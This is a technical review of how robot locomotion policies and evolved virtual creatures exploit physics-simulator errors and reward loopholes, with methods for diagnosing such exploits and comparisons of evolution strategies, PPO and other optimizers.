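If a gait collapses in a different physics engine, that suggests it exploited an error in the first, since the two engines are unlikely to share exactly the same error. But the second engine's own flaws or default settings could also cause the collapse.

In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to stand up and walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses PhysX, and then ran the policy in MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets the motors' rotor inertia to zero by default. The policy failed in MuJoCo with the same setting, but no longer failed in any of the reported test conditions when the rotor inertia was 0.005 kg m². Its mean squared error in following turning commands was still 1.8 to 2.9 times as large as in Isaac Gym. *SKooP* doesn't explain the failure, but a plausible reason is that a joint without rotor inertia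 is very light, so a stiff controller can make it vibrate too fast for the time step. Anyone who had stopped after the first MuJoCo run would have mistaken a usable gait for an exploit.

Fu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison because they changed the engine while keeping the humanoid and its task the same. In one long training run in MuJoCo, PhySA, a reward scheme for smoother walking, cut joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with a rival scheme. In IsaacLab, Isaac Gym's successor, the reduction was 2.2%, indistinguishable from zero, and making the smoothness reward 50 to 60 times as strong didn't help.

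The evidence doesn't establish that the gain depended on MuJoCo's physics. When the researchers repeated the MuJoCo comparison with three seeds, the reduction was only 7.2%, which was also indistinguishable from zero, so there may have been little gain for the second engine to remove. The researchers suspect the time step, because joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold when they retrained PhySA in MuJoCo with a step of 1/60 s instead of 0.003 s. This shows that the step strongly affects measured joint acceleration, which they calculate from differences between successive joint positions. Testing whether the longer step also removes PhySA's advantage would require running the rival scheme at that step.

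Sometimes all the simulators are wrong in different ways. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, ran one PPO policy on a four-legged robot with an arm. With the arm held low, the robot twisted persistently from side to side in Isaac Gym. In MuJoCo it moved smoothly, but its feet slid while it stood still. Raising a MuJoCo friction setting from 1 to 100 nearly stopped the sliding and gave almost perfect scores for standing, a result the researchers attribute to unrealistically strong grip. The real robot showed no persistent twisting with the arm low, but it shook with the arm high.

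Matching the settings of two engines isn't always possible. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) tested a robot's grip on a sponge, and the contact settings fitted in MuJoCo had no equivalent in the PhysX version. That mismatch alone could have caused a transfer to fail. An engine checked against the real machine gives a better test. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) used a MuJoCo model validated against hardware as the second simulator for behaviours learned in IsaacLab.

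Before running the suspicious gait, one should match the masses, rotor inertias, damping, friction and motor limits as far as possible, and confirm that the control gait works. One should also check the scoring code. When Fu and colleagues moved their task to a smaller robot, they kept a bonus for holding the body above 1.1 m. The new robot was 0.79 m tall, so it could never earn the bonus and incurred a penalty at every step.

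### Add small disturbances, then try hardware

Small random pushes, noise in the motor commands and varied starting postures should disrupt an exploit that depends on landing at the right fraction of a time step. Changing the time step by about 1% targets such an exploit more specifically, because it shifts every landing relative to the engine's contact checks while barely affecting the engine's accuracy.

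Fragility alone is weak evidence of an exploit, given how sensitive Young and Pugeault's ordinary policies were. Robustness doesn't rule out an exploit either. If an engine adds energy at every hard landing, whatever the timing, a gait that exploits this error can be robust.

A real machine can't gain energy from a numerical error, so a gait that performs as well on hardware as in simulation is almost certainly lawful. Failure on hardware is harder to interpret, because delays, sensor noise and wear can make a lawful gait fail too. The test is also slow, can break the robot, and is impossible for simulated bodies that nobody has built, such as HalfCheetah.

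### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose researchers speed up the Hopper environment by taking one engine step of 0.008 s per motor command instead of four steps of 0.002 s. They design the joint stops as undamped springs, which should return exactly the energy they receive. One policy hops at 3.6 m/s, bending its knee hard against the stop before each take-off, and has a return of 4,600. The control, an ordinary policy, has a return of 3,100.

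The researchers run both policies for 50 episodes at each of three step lengths. The energy columns give the suspicious gait's average energy terms per hop, measured from one flight phase to the next. The gait is steady, so the four terms should add up to zero.

| Engine step (s) | Motors (J) | Dampers (J) | Floor (J) | Knee stop (J) | Speed (m/s) | Episodes without a fall | Mean return | Control's mean return |
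| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.008 | +22 | −26 | −5 | +9 | 3.6 | 50 | 4,600 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | +24 | −21 | −4.5 | +1.5 | 2.6 | 41 | 3,200 | 3,050 |
| 0.002 | +24 | −20 | −4.3 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 38 | 2,900 | 3,000 |

At the long timestep, the knee stop supplies 9 J per hop, more than a quarter of the energy the gait uses. In the log, the knee reaches the stop at 28 radians per second and turns up to 13 degrees past it before the engine applies any restoring torque. When the researchers restart the simulation from a state just before this moment, the shin enters the stop with 20 J and leaves it with 29 J at the long timestep, but only 20.3 J at the shortest.

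In a second engine, both the suspicious policy and the control fall within one second in every episode, so the test can't show whether the suspicious policy relies on an exploit. The researchers find that the rotor inertia is set to zero in this engine. After they correct it and use a time step of 0.002 s, the control has a mean return of 2,900 and the suspicious policy has 2,800.

The policy exploits late detection at the knee stop, and its lead over the control depends on this. The energy audit and the restarted segment identify the mechanism. Shorter time steps remove the lead, and the second engine gives the same result once its settings match. Without the exploit, the policy is an ordinary hopper that falls more often than the control. The remaining difference in return is too small to distinguish from chance with 50 episodes. A flaw that both engines share could still be inflating both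 policies' returns.

### The bias from picking the best score

A simulated score can be too high even without a dramatic exploit, simply because the optimizer has picked the best of many candidates. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal measure of this, the simulation optimization bias. They treat the simulator's uncertain parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and delays, as random. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of policy θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, and the optimizer sees only the average over n sampled simulators:

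Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The bias is

b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

The left-hand term is the winning policy's expected score on the simulators used to select it. The right-hand term is the best average return any policy can achieve over all simulators. The bias can't be negative because the truly best policy was also a candidate, so the winner scores at least as well on every sample.

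Suppose every candidate has a true return of 3,000, and each score carries an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. On average, the best score will be 3,154 among 10 candidates, 3,251 among 100, and 3,324 among 1,000. Because the candidates are all equally good, the whole excess over 3,000 comes from selection.

The bias itself is intractable, because computing it requires the truly best policy. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap of a candidate policy θᶜ, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible. Their estimate is

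Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

On average, the estimated gap exceeds the true gap by exactly the bias b, so the estimate is conservative. The method trains the candidate on one set of simulators and then draws several new sets. On each new set, it trains a reference policy, starting from the candidate, and compares the two policies using identical starting states and noise. If the candidate beats the reference, the method substitutes a better reference or counts the difference as zero. It then resamples the differences (the bootstrap) to get an upper confidence limit on the gap. If the limit is too high, the method starts again with a new candidate and more simulators, since the expected bias never grows as the number of simulators n increases.

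The researchers tested the method on two real balancing machines, neither of which walks. One was a plate that has to keep a ball at its centre. On that machine, policies trained in a single simulator failed in all but two trials, while policies trained across varied simulators mostly worked.

The bias b can be zero even when much of the return comes from an exploit. If all the sampled simulators share the same integrator error, the exploit's gain is part of J(θ, ξ) for every ξ, so both terms of b include it. For b to measure exploits, the sampled simulators would have to differ in whatever produces them, such as the time step, the contact settings or the engine.

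## Creatures whose bodies and controllers evolve together

Most research on evolved virtual creatures goes back to work Karl Sims published in 1994. His creatures were rigid blocks connected by motorised joints. A typical run had a population of 300, of which the best fifth survived each generation, and lasted 50 to 100 generations.

Sims warned that such creatures would exploit their simulator, and that any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors, would "inevitably be discovered and exploited". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes, gave the details much later. The accounts are first-hand, since its co-authors include Sims, as well as Nick Cheney and Peter Krčah, whose creatures are described below.

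### Swimmers that twitched and jumpers that hit themselves

Sims's first simulator used a simple Euler integrator. It worked well for ordinary movements but accumulated errors in fast ones. Evolution produced swimmers that rapidly twitched small body parts, gained energy from the errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The size of the twitching parts probably mattered as well as their speed. If a mutation halves every dimension of a limb, its mass falls to an eighth and its moment of inertia about the joint to 1/32. In the version Sims published, a motor's maximum strength was proportional to the maximum cross-sectional area of the two parts it joined. If that means the larger of the two areas, the shrunken limb on a big torso keeps a motor sized for the torso, and that motor can give the limb 32 times its former angular acceleration.

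Sims's joints also had springs that pushed a limb back when it passed its limit. If a limb halves in every dimension while its density and the spring's stiffness stay the same, the square of its angular frequency, w², rises 32-fold. Explicit Euler integration with time step h adds a fraction (wh)² of the energy at each step, so a gain of 0.1% per step becomes 3.2%.

The water can add energy too. Sims modelled drag as a force proportional to a surface's area A and its speed v. With a drag constant c, explicit Euler gives a part of mass m the new speed

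v(t+h) = (1 − cAh/m) · v(t)

When cAh/m is above 1, the drag reverses the part's motion instead of slowing it. Above 2, the part speeds up with each step, so the drag supplies energy. For a flat paddle moving face-on, A/m depends only on density and thickness, so evolution can reach the unstable range by making the paddle thinner. Lehman and colleagues attribute the energy to integration errors in general and don't say whether it came from the joint springs or the drag.

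The published simulator used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator, which estimates its error and adjusts the step size accordingly. It typically took between one and five steps per thirtieth of a second. The adjustable step was presumably meant to stop creatures from exploiting integration errors, since a limb that twitches too fast for the current step makes the integrator shorten the step.

The jumpers relied on a different flaw, an error in the collision code that threw the whole creature into the air when two of its body parts touched at their corners in a certain way. A mailing-list post, *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, gives a similar account, in which creatures gained momentum by knocking two parts together and Sims discovered the bug that way. Sims's web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), links to a video of outtakes that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

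A simple check would expose some throws of this kind. Two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so a collision between them cannot change the path of the body's centre of mass. If a creature is in the air and its centre of mass turns upwards when two of its corners meet, the engine's calculation is wrong. The check is harder on the ground, because one part can push the other against the floor and the floor pushes back, so one has to check that the energy balances instead.

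Sims also fixed the collision bug, though it is less clear how. His published simulator went back and shortened a step when new overlaps exceeded a tolerance. After the repairs, evolution produced many other ways of moving that did not violate the physics.

### Would evolution inevitably find such flaws?

Sims's "inevitably" is probably too strong. A run of 100 generations tests roughly 24,000 new creatures. If one new creature in 10,000 triggers a particular flaw by chance, the run has a 91% chance of including at least one such creature. At one in a million, the chance is 2.4%. The first creature to trigger the flaw also has to score well enough to survive.

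This calculation treats every creature as an independent draw, so it understates the risk from flaws that reward small changes. An offspring that twitches slightly faster than its parent gains slightly more energy from the integrator, so selection can gradually lead a population to exploit the flaw. Finding the corner bug looks more like a lucky accident, since a creature whose corners nearly touch gains nothing.

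Rounding errors seem an unlikely source of useful energy. Single-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a ten-second trial in Sims's simulator typically took no more than 1,500 steps. If rounding added that fraction of the energy at every step, the total gain would be about 0.01%. Rounding errors could matter more where a calculation magnifies them, for example by dividing by a number close to zero, but none of the exploits described here depended on rounding errors.

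### Soft robots that shrank to get a longer time step

Cheney and his colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots made of many cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the longest time step each robot could tolerate. It gave shorter steps to robots with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which led the simulator to use a long time step. Within one step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them out with a large upward force. This added energy, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

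A simple model suggests why the rule was risky. Take n equal masses m in a line, joined by springs of stiffness k. The highest frequency at which the line can vibrate is

w = 2 · √(k/m) · cos(π/2n)

The highest natural frequency, w, is 1.41√(k/m) for two masses joined by a spring and approaches 2√(k/m) for a very long line of them. The longest stable step is proportional to 1/w, so the limit for a two-mass body is only about 1.4 times the limit for a body with a thousand masses. The number of cells matters even less in ground contact, because the frequency at which a bottom cell bounces depends mainly on its own mass and the stiffness of the contact. In the worst case described earlier, the energy added by late detection is proportional to (wh)², so doubling the step h quadruples it.

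The researchers made three changes:

- They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce penetration of the ground.

The step adjustment addresses the cause. Extra damping removes energy from every landing, even in physically valid gaits. A higher minimum size rules out the bodies known to cause trouble, but it also excludes small robots that might have moved properly. Lehman and colleagues report the changes together, so there is no way to tell whether one alone would have been enough.

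The integrator in Sims's repaired simulator estimated the error of each step as the creature moved. The soft-robot simulator instead predicted the error from the number of cells, which the genome controlled. Any such prediction creates selection pressure toward bodies for which it is wrong.

Some current work still allows very small bodies. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) uses Evolution Gym, a two-dimensional soft-body simulator, and accepts any robot with at least three active cells. Each body mutation changes one cell. Allowing such small bodies is a problem only if a robot's size affects how accurately the engine simulates it. The same concern would apply if a language model proposed the bodies, because selection would still depend on the simulator's scores.

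### Towers that fall over

People often tell these stories alongside others in which the simulator worked correctly. In one, Sims scored land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted to keep moving.

When a uniform tower topples flat without sliding, its centre moves sideways by half its height. A 10 m tower therefore averages 0.5 m/s over the ten seconds, and a tower twice as tall averages twice that speed.

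The tower was a reward loophole because it would also have fallen in a correct simulation. In an energy audit, its gravitational energy turns into kinetic energy and the remainder R stays near zero. The gravitational energy came from the experiment's rule that every creature starts at full height, however tall its genome makes it, and not from a motor or a physics-engine error. When the body evolves, the genome determines how much energy it starts with, whereas the designer decides this for a fixed body.

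Sims's remedy was to simulate each creature without friction or motor forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and then start the scored trial. Any body that falls by itself loses that energy before scoring begins, but a tower with a broad, flat base could stay standing and topple itself during the trial.

Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, chose a simpler remedy when they rebuilt Sims's system. Their trials lasted 100 simulated seconds, and they ignored the first 12.5. A creature could in principle get around this by balancing until then before it fell, but that would take more control than falling at once, and the fall would count for little in a trial that long.

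Krčah met the same problem in jumping experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) presented an algorithm that evolves a robot's body and neural network together, starting from minimal structures. For jumping, Krčah first scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but evolution occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

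He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as high. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung up into the air.

This needs no energy from the physics engine. If the head weighs ten times as much as the foot, lowering the head by 7 cm releases enough energy to raise the foot by 70 cm, ignoring the pole's weight and the kinetic energy of the motion. The improvement in score looked suspicious, but anyone watching the video could see what had happened. Halving the time step would have left the score about the same, because the flaw was in the scoring rule.

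### What happened when others rebuilt the system

Sims wrote his own physics code, but later researchers often used engines made for games. Their reports show what they had to restrict to make evolution work.

Taylor and Massey, whose exploding creatures were described earlier, tried to limit the forces on the joints and also aborted unstable creatures that triggered too many warnings from the physics engine. Creatures could still benefit from errors that produced only a few warnings. Taylor and Massey found a later version of the engine, MathEngine, much more stable.

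They also built their creatures from cylinders with rounded ends, because collisions between these are faster to compute than collisions between blocks. As a side effect, the creatures had no corners to strike together, so Sims's jumping bug could not have occurred in the same form.

Most of the researchers' other problems were loopholes. When they scored swimmers on the distance moved by the centre of mass, some creatures gave one push and then drifted to a halt. Others started folded up, then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any swimming. These tricks were hard to get rid of once they had spread through the population, because small mutations did not turn them into a better way of swimming. In some runs, the researchers instead scored the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least.

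Miconi and Channon restricted the motors more tightly. Each could apply at most 4 N and turn at no more than 4 radians per second, or about 2 degrees per engine step of 0.01 s. They also gave a limb with dimensions x, y and z the mass

m = 0.8 · tanh(xyz)

so that no limb could weigh more than 0.8, however large it became. This limits how heavy one part can be relative to another, which helps iterative solvers, but small limbs can still be extremely light. A creature that benefits from a huge, light limb would not be exploiting the engine, because the researchers chose the rule.

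Their error reduction parameter of 0.015 also weakened the engine's corrections. This parameter plays the role of β in Baumgarte stabilization. For an overlap of 2 cm and a step of 0.01 s, the correction speed is 0.03 m/s, compared with 0.4 m/s at the β of 0.2 used earlier. The drawback is that overlapping parts take longer to separate.

Miconi and Channon report no engine exploit, but one type of creature would be worth checking. "Bouncers" moved one or more joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward. The researchers observed exactly one limb cycle per jump, as one would expect from a well-tuned hopper that didn't exploit the simulator. But with fast joints and repeated landings, the simulator can also add energy by detecting contacts late. Running the finished creatures at half the time step would show whether it did.

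In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami took a different precaution by allowing each hinge to turn about only one axis, "to ensure a maximum of stability". Their creatures evolved to throw a block, and many hit it with a limb as they released it. The simulator might also add energy during these fast blows. On average across 17 runs, the throwing distance rose and then levelled off. That makes a runaway energy gain unlikely, although a small, limited gain from each blow would produce the same kind of curve.

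They designed their program to switch between several physics engines, mainly so that they could use upgrades and run it on different operating systems. This would also have made it easy to test a finished creature in a second engine, but they describe results only from the Open Dynamics Engine.

Some systems let the body's shape evolve but restrict the physical properties of its parts. In Turk's *Sticky Feet*, creatures are point masses joined by springs that lengthen and shorten rhythmically. Mutations can add, remove and reconnect springs, but every spring has the same stiffness and damping, and Turk limits the springs' length and frequency. A creature therefore cannot evolve a stiffer spring to gain energy from the integrator.

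Turk's creatures move by changing the friction at each point. The friction force is

F = −k · f · v

where v is the point's velocity, k is a constant and f is the sum of contributions from the springs attached to the point. Some contributions are negative. If f itself became negative, friction would push the point in the direction it was already moving and add energy. Turk's program keeps f between 0 and 1, which prevents this. He reports no exploit, and doesn't say whether he chose any of these limits to avoid one.

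A controller can exploit a simulator flaw without any change to the body. In the video game NERO, only the robots' controllers evolved, yet the robots developed a wiggle that used a bug in the game engine to climb vertical walls. An evolving body gives the search more ways to reach a flaw. The search can make a limb too light for the time step, add more parts than the solver can handle well, or shape two parts so that they meet at an awkward angle. Evolution may produce bodies that the engine simulates inaccurately, even if the engine is accurate for the bodies its users had in mind.

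### How much the anecdotes can show

The collection contains 32 stories, a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submitted in response to requests on digital evolution mailing lists. The cases show that exploits happen and how some of them work, but not how often they happen, because nobody was asked to report the runs in which nothing strange occurred. The proportion published, 32 out of 90, reflects which stories the organisers liked, and they probably preferred those with a simple explanation.

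Another weakness is the reliance on memory, since Sims's stories appeared in the collection 24 years after his experiments. Lehman and colleagues describe the journal version as fact-checked, and Sims's 1994 warning makes it unlikely that the exploits arose in the retelling. The exact mechanisms are less certain, because the collection gives no energy measurements or comparison at a shorter time step for the twitching swimmers and the corner-striking jumpers.

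The rebuilt systems provide useful balance because the researchers who built them were not looking for amusing failures. Miconi and Channon ran their experiment 15 times, and 14 runs produced locomotion of some kind. Even if careful checks had found no exploits in any of the 15 runs, the true share of runs with exploits could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. They report no such checks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

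## Evolution strategies, PPO and SAC on the same robot bodies

When the designer fixes the body, several optimizers can work on the same problem, so a difference in behaviour is easier to trace to the optimizer. The most informative comparison of this kind is by Pagliuca and colleagues, who trained OpenAI-ES and PPO on PyBullet's Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid, with 10 runs per body and 50 million simulator steps per run. The policies were small neural networks, with one layer of 50 neurons for most bodies and two layers of 256 for the Humanoid. PPO ran with its default settings.

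### Two sets of rewards

The researchers used both optimizers to train policies with PyBullet's stock rewards, which suit reinforcement learning, and again with rewards they had designed for OpenAI-ES. The table lists the terms in each set. All bonuses and penalties apply at every step, except the penalty for falling.

| Term | Stock rewards | Rewards tuned for OpenAI-ES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed towards the target | all bodies | all bodies |
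| Bonus for staying upright | 2 for Humanoid, 1 for the others | 0.75 for Humanoid, 0.01 for Ant |
| Cost of motor power (weight) | 8.5 for Humanoid, 2 for the others | none |
| Cost of squared commands (weight) | 0.425 for Humanoid, 0.1 for the others | 0.01 for Ant and apparently Humanoid |
| Cost of joints at their limits | 0.1 per joint | 0.1 per joint for HalfCheetah and Ant, a penalty of unstated size for Humanoid |
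| Cost of falling | 1 | none |
| Cost of facing away from the target | none | 0.1 per radian for Humanoid |

With the default rewards, OpenAI-ES earned higher returns than PPO on every body except the Humanoid, but PPO's robots walked much farther. Most of the ES robots stood still, and the ES Humanoid moved in place to delay falling.

Standing still is attractive because a Hopper that never moves collects a reward of 1 per step, or about 1000 in an episode. A clumsy Hopper that travels at 0.5 m/s collects 1.5 per step before penalties, so it has to survive 667 steps to match that total. Few moving policies last that long early in training. If the reward is speed alone, standing still earns nothing, so even a short lunge is an improvement.

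The researchers therefore began their own reward functions by rewarding speed alone. That worked for Hopper and Walker2D, which cannot fall sideways. In some HalfCheetah runs the robot left some of its joints unused, and a penalty of 0.1 for every joint at its limit fixed this. Some Ants slid forward and fell, or stopped moving, until the researchers added a very small bonus, along with a very small penalty for large commands.

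PPO did badly with these rewards on every body except the Humanoid. The Hoppers and Walkers never improved, while the HalfCheetahs and Ants improved for a while and then got worse.

### How the Humanoid jumped off its joint stops

The simulator exploit appeared while the researchers were looking for a reward that would make the ES Humanoid walk. It worked in four steps:

1. The motors push some joints to their limits and keep pushing. A rigid stop would hold the joints there, but in the simulation they turn past the limits.
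2. The engine applies a torque that pushes each joint back towards its permitted range. The motors hold the joints beyond the limits for several steps against this torque.
3. The motors reverse. Their torque and the engine's correcting torque now act in the same direction.
4. The limbs swing back under the combined torque and throw the body towards the target. The robot moves fast for a short time and then falls.

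A real, springy joint could do some of this. Suppose a motor has a torque of 100 N m and the stop is an undamped spring with a stiffness of 1000 N m per radian. Starting from rest at the limit, the motor can push the joint 0.2 radians too far, which stores 20 J in the spring. The spring then pushes back with 200 N m, so the total torque is 300 N m when the motor reverses. The joint returns to its limit with 40 J, because the spring adds its 20 J to the 20 J that the motor alone would have supplied over the same angle.

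A springy stop can therefore double the energy of the swing without creating any, because the motor supplied the spring's share while pushing the joint into the stop. In this example, a single push that returned more than 40 J would prove that the simulator had added energy. Without that measurement, calling the jump an exploit depends on the researchers' judgement and on the assumption that the designer meant the joints to stop at their limits.

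### The penalty that removed the jump

The researchers removed the jumps with a penalty for pushing joints past their limits. They also raised the upright bonus to 0.75 to make falls less likely, and added the penalty for facing away from the target. The Humanoid then walked well in most runs.

Their description does not make clear how large the penalty was. They call it a "fifth component" added to the four-part reward they had used for the Ant, but that reward already included a penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit. Either the jumps appeared despite this penalty and the Humanoid needed a larger one, or "fifth" refers to the joint penalty's place in the stock reward and the Humanoid's reward had not included it until then.

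A penalty of 0.1 per joint per step looks too small to stop the jumps. Holding ten joints at their limits for ten steps would lose the Humanoid 10 points, while a leap that carried it forward at 3 m/s for 100 steps before it fell would earn 300 points for speed. The next table, which leaves out all penalties, shows that the size of the upright bonus matters much more.

| Bonus per step | Return from the leap and fall | Return from standing for 1000 steps |
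| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 301 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 375 | 750 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,000 |

With these invented figures, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.75 would make the leap less profitable than standing still, even without a joint penalty. The researchers credit the penalty with ending the jumps, and they may have watched the robots after each change. But they don't report separate results for the penalty and the bonus, so a reader who wants to copy the repair should copy both.

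### Whether PPO would have found the same jump

PPO never trained on the Humanoid reward that produced the jumps. The stock set penalizes joints at their limits, and PPO trained on the ES set only after the researchers had added the new penalty. The stock set also gives the Humanoid 2 points per step for staying up, which discourages any leap that ends in a fall. The absence of these jumps under PPO is therefore no evidence that PPO avoids the flaw.

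PPO trained without a joint penalty on Hopper and Walker2D, because the ES rewards for those bodies include only speed. But it learned nothing useful there, and an optimizer that cannot get a robot to take a few steps is unlikely to find a well-timed reversal of the motors. A fair test would keep the bonus PPO needs and remove only the joint penalty.

OpenAI-ES also trained Hopper and Walker2D on speed alone, and the researchers mention no joint-stop jumps on those bodies. So the same optimizer in the same engine did not always exploit the flaw, even without a penalty for doing so. Perhaps ordinary hopping and walking were easy enough to find on bodies that can't fall sideways, while a violent lunge was the easiest way for the Humanoid to gain speed.

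The number of Humanoid runs that jumped is also missing, and without it nobody can say how many PPO runs a comparison would need. If none of ten PPO runs jumped, the true jump rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Does randomness in the actions explain the difference?

Pagliuca and colleagues hypothesize that the two optimizers responded so differently to the rewards because they add different amounts of noise to the robots' actions. OpenAI-ES adds almost none, so a robot can find a stable posture and hold it. PPO adds large random commands, so its robots have to learn to stay upright before they can walk, and the bonus helps them learn this. The experiment did not isolate the effect of noise, because it changed the whole optimizer.

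Two of the three researchers, Milano and Nolfi, followed this up in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They trained OpenAI-ES on Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid with three levels of action noise. Small noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, gave better results than no noise on Hopper and Humanoid and about the same on Walker2D. Noise of the kind PPO uses, with a standard deviation that starts near 1, gave worse results than no noise on all three bodies. The amount of noise therefore strongly affects how well OpenAI-ES performs. The comparison measures performance and not behaviour, so it doesn't show whether heavy noise would prevent the robots from standing still or jumping off their joint stops.

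The support is clearer in two Atari games. In Centipede and Breakout, OpenAI-ES usually moved the player to one precise position and kept it there. PPO, whose random actions would knock the player out of position, learned to play from many positions. Staying in one position worked better in Centipede but worse in Breakout. An exploit that needs the same precise movement repeatedly might also be easier for OpenAI-ES than for PPO, whose random actions would disrupt it.

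Milano and Nolfi added two more reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and trained all four optimizers on Hopper and Walker2D with and without the upright bonus. These results support the hypothesis less strongly.

| Optimizer | Policy | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI-ES | almost deterministic | walks | stands still |
| PPO | random | falls after a few steps | improves |
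| TD3 | deterministic | fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | improves |
| SAC | random | walks in most runs | similar on average, with less variation between runs |

TD3 needs the bonus, as PPO does, and SAC can mostly do without it. Randomness in the policy therefore can't be the whole explanation, because TD3 would then behave like OpenAI-ES and SAC like PPO. TD3 trains a deterministic policy but adds noise to its actions while it gathers experience, which might explain why it needs the bonus. This doesn't explain the result for SAC. Milano and Nolfi suggest that the algorithms also differ in how well they explore.

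TD3 can also fall into the standing-still loophole if the bonus is large enough. Reda and colleagues trained it on PyBullet's Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. It fell forward with no bonus, learned to walk with a bonus of 1, and stood still with a bonus of 5. OpenAI-ES stood still on the same body with a bonus of only 1. Testing at a single setting could therefore make an optimizer look immune to a loophole that it would fall into at another setting. The same may be true of simulator exploits, though this experiment concerns only a reward loophole.

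### Humanoids that walk sideways, backwards or on one leg

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced OpenAI-ES, the optimizer that Pagliuca and colleagues later used. In MuJoCo, its Humanoids sometimes learned to walk sideways or backwards, with returns between 70% and 100% of the best achievable. Salimans and colleagues never saw such gaits with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that, like PPO, explores with random actions. They list this among their key findings and take it as a sign that the two methods explore in qualitatively different ways.

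These gaits are not in themselves exploits. The reward depends on how fast the body moves in one direction, not on which way it faces, so a Humanoid can earn it by walking backwards. The motion can also obey the laws of physics, since people can walk backwards and sideways too. The unusual gaits scored no better than the best ordinary one. A gait that gained energy from simulator errors would normally have an advantage, although a clumsy gait could waste that energy.

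A simpler search method found a similar variety. In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a single matrix M that multiplies the body's sensor readings to give the motor commands. Their method, augmented random search, draws random matrices δ, tries out M + νδ and M − νδ, where ν sets the size of the change, and records the two returns r₊ and r₋. It then updates the matrix:

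M ← M + (α / bσ_R) · Σ (r₊ − r₋) · δ

α is the step size, b is the number of directions that the method keeps, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns in that batch. Some versions keep only the directions with the best returns.

The method needs so little computation that Mania and colleagues could run it with 100 different seeds on each body. Some of their Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These gaits came from seeds on which training was slow, which is consistent with the gaits being local optima. Mania and colleagues note that earlier work with reinforcement learning had also produced several gaits for humanoid models, so varied gaits are not unique to methods that search over parameters.

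Whether a search finds a good gait depends heavily on the seed. Random search trained good policies on about 70% of seeds for most bodies, but on only 20% for Walker2D. An experimenter who ran three seeds would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no good Walker2D run, and the same chance of missing an exploit that occurs on one seed in five.

Random search also runs into the standing-still loophole. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, describes MuJoCo bodies that collected the survival bonus by standing still for a thousand steps. The Humanoid's bonus is 5 per step, so standing still earns nearly 5,000, and falling forward at the end adds a little more. Other researchers had treated returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as signs of success, but a motionless Humanoid passes the first and comes close to the second.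 Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and set their own threshold at 6,000. They suspect, as Pagliuca and colleagues later did, that the bonus was added to help policies with random actions.

### PPO and an evolutionary algorithm in MuJoCo

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Neural Network Driven Locomotion of General Bodies*, Kammerland and Hjohlman (2018) also compared training methods on fixed bodies. They trained a planar walker, a four-legged robot on an obstacle course and a humanoid in MuJoCo. They used PPO, an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 128 neural networks, and a hybrid that evolved networks first and then improved them with PPO. The evolutionary algorithm divided its population into niches, groups of similar networks partly shielded from competition with other groups, so that different gaits could coexist.

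All the walking rewards were mainly for forward speed. The planar walker's bonus for staying up was only 0.001 per step, which added about 2 points per episode to a mediocre walker's return of 4,000. So an episode lasted about 2,000 steps, and a return of 4,000 means an average speed of about 2 m/s. PPO's walkers usually reached a return of about 7,000, or 3.5 m/s, with fairly stable running gaits.

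This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that PPO needs a large bonus. In PyBullet, PPO's Walkers made no progress when rewarded for speed alone, but the walkers, engines and implementations all differed, and the thesis doesn't isolate which of these mattered. PPO may therefore need the bonus only in that set-up.

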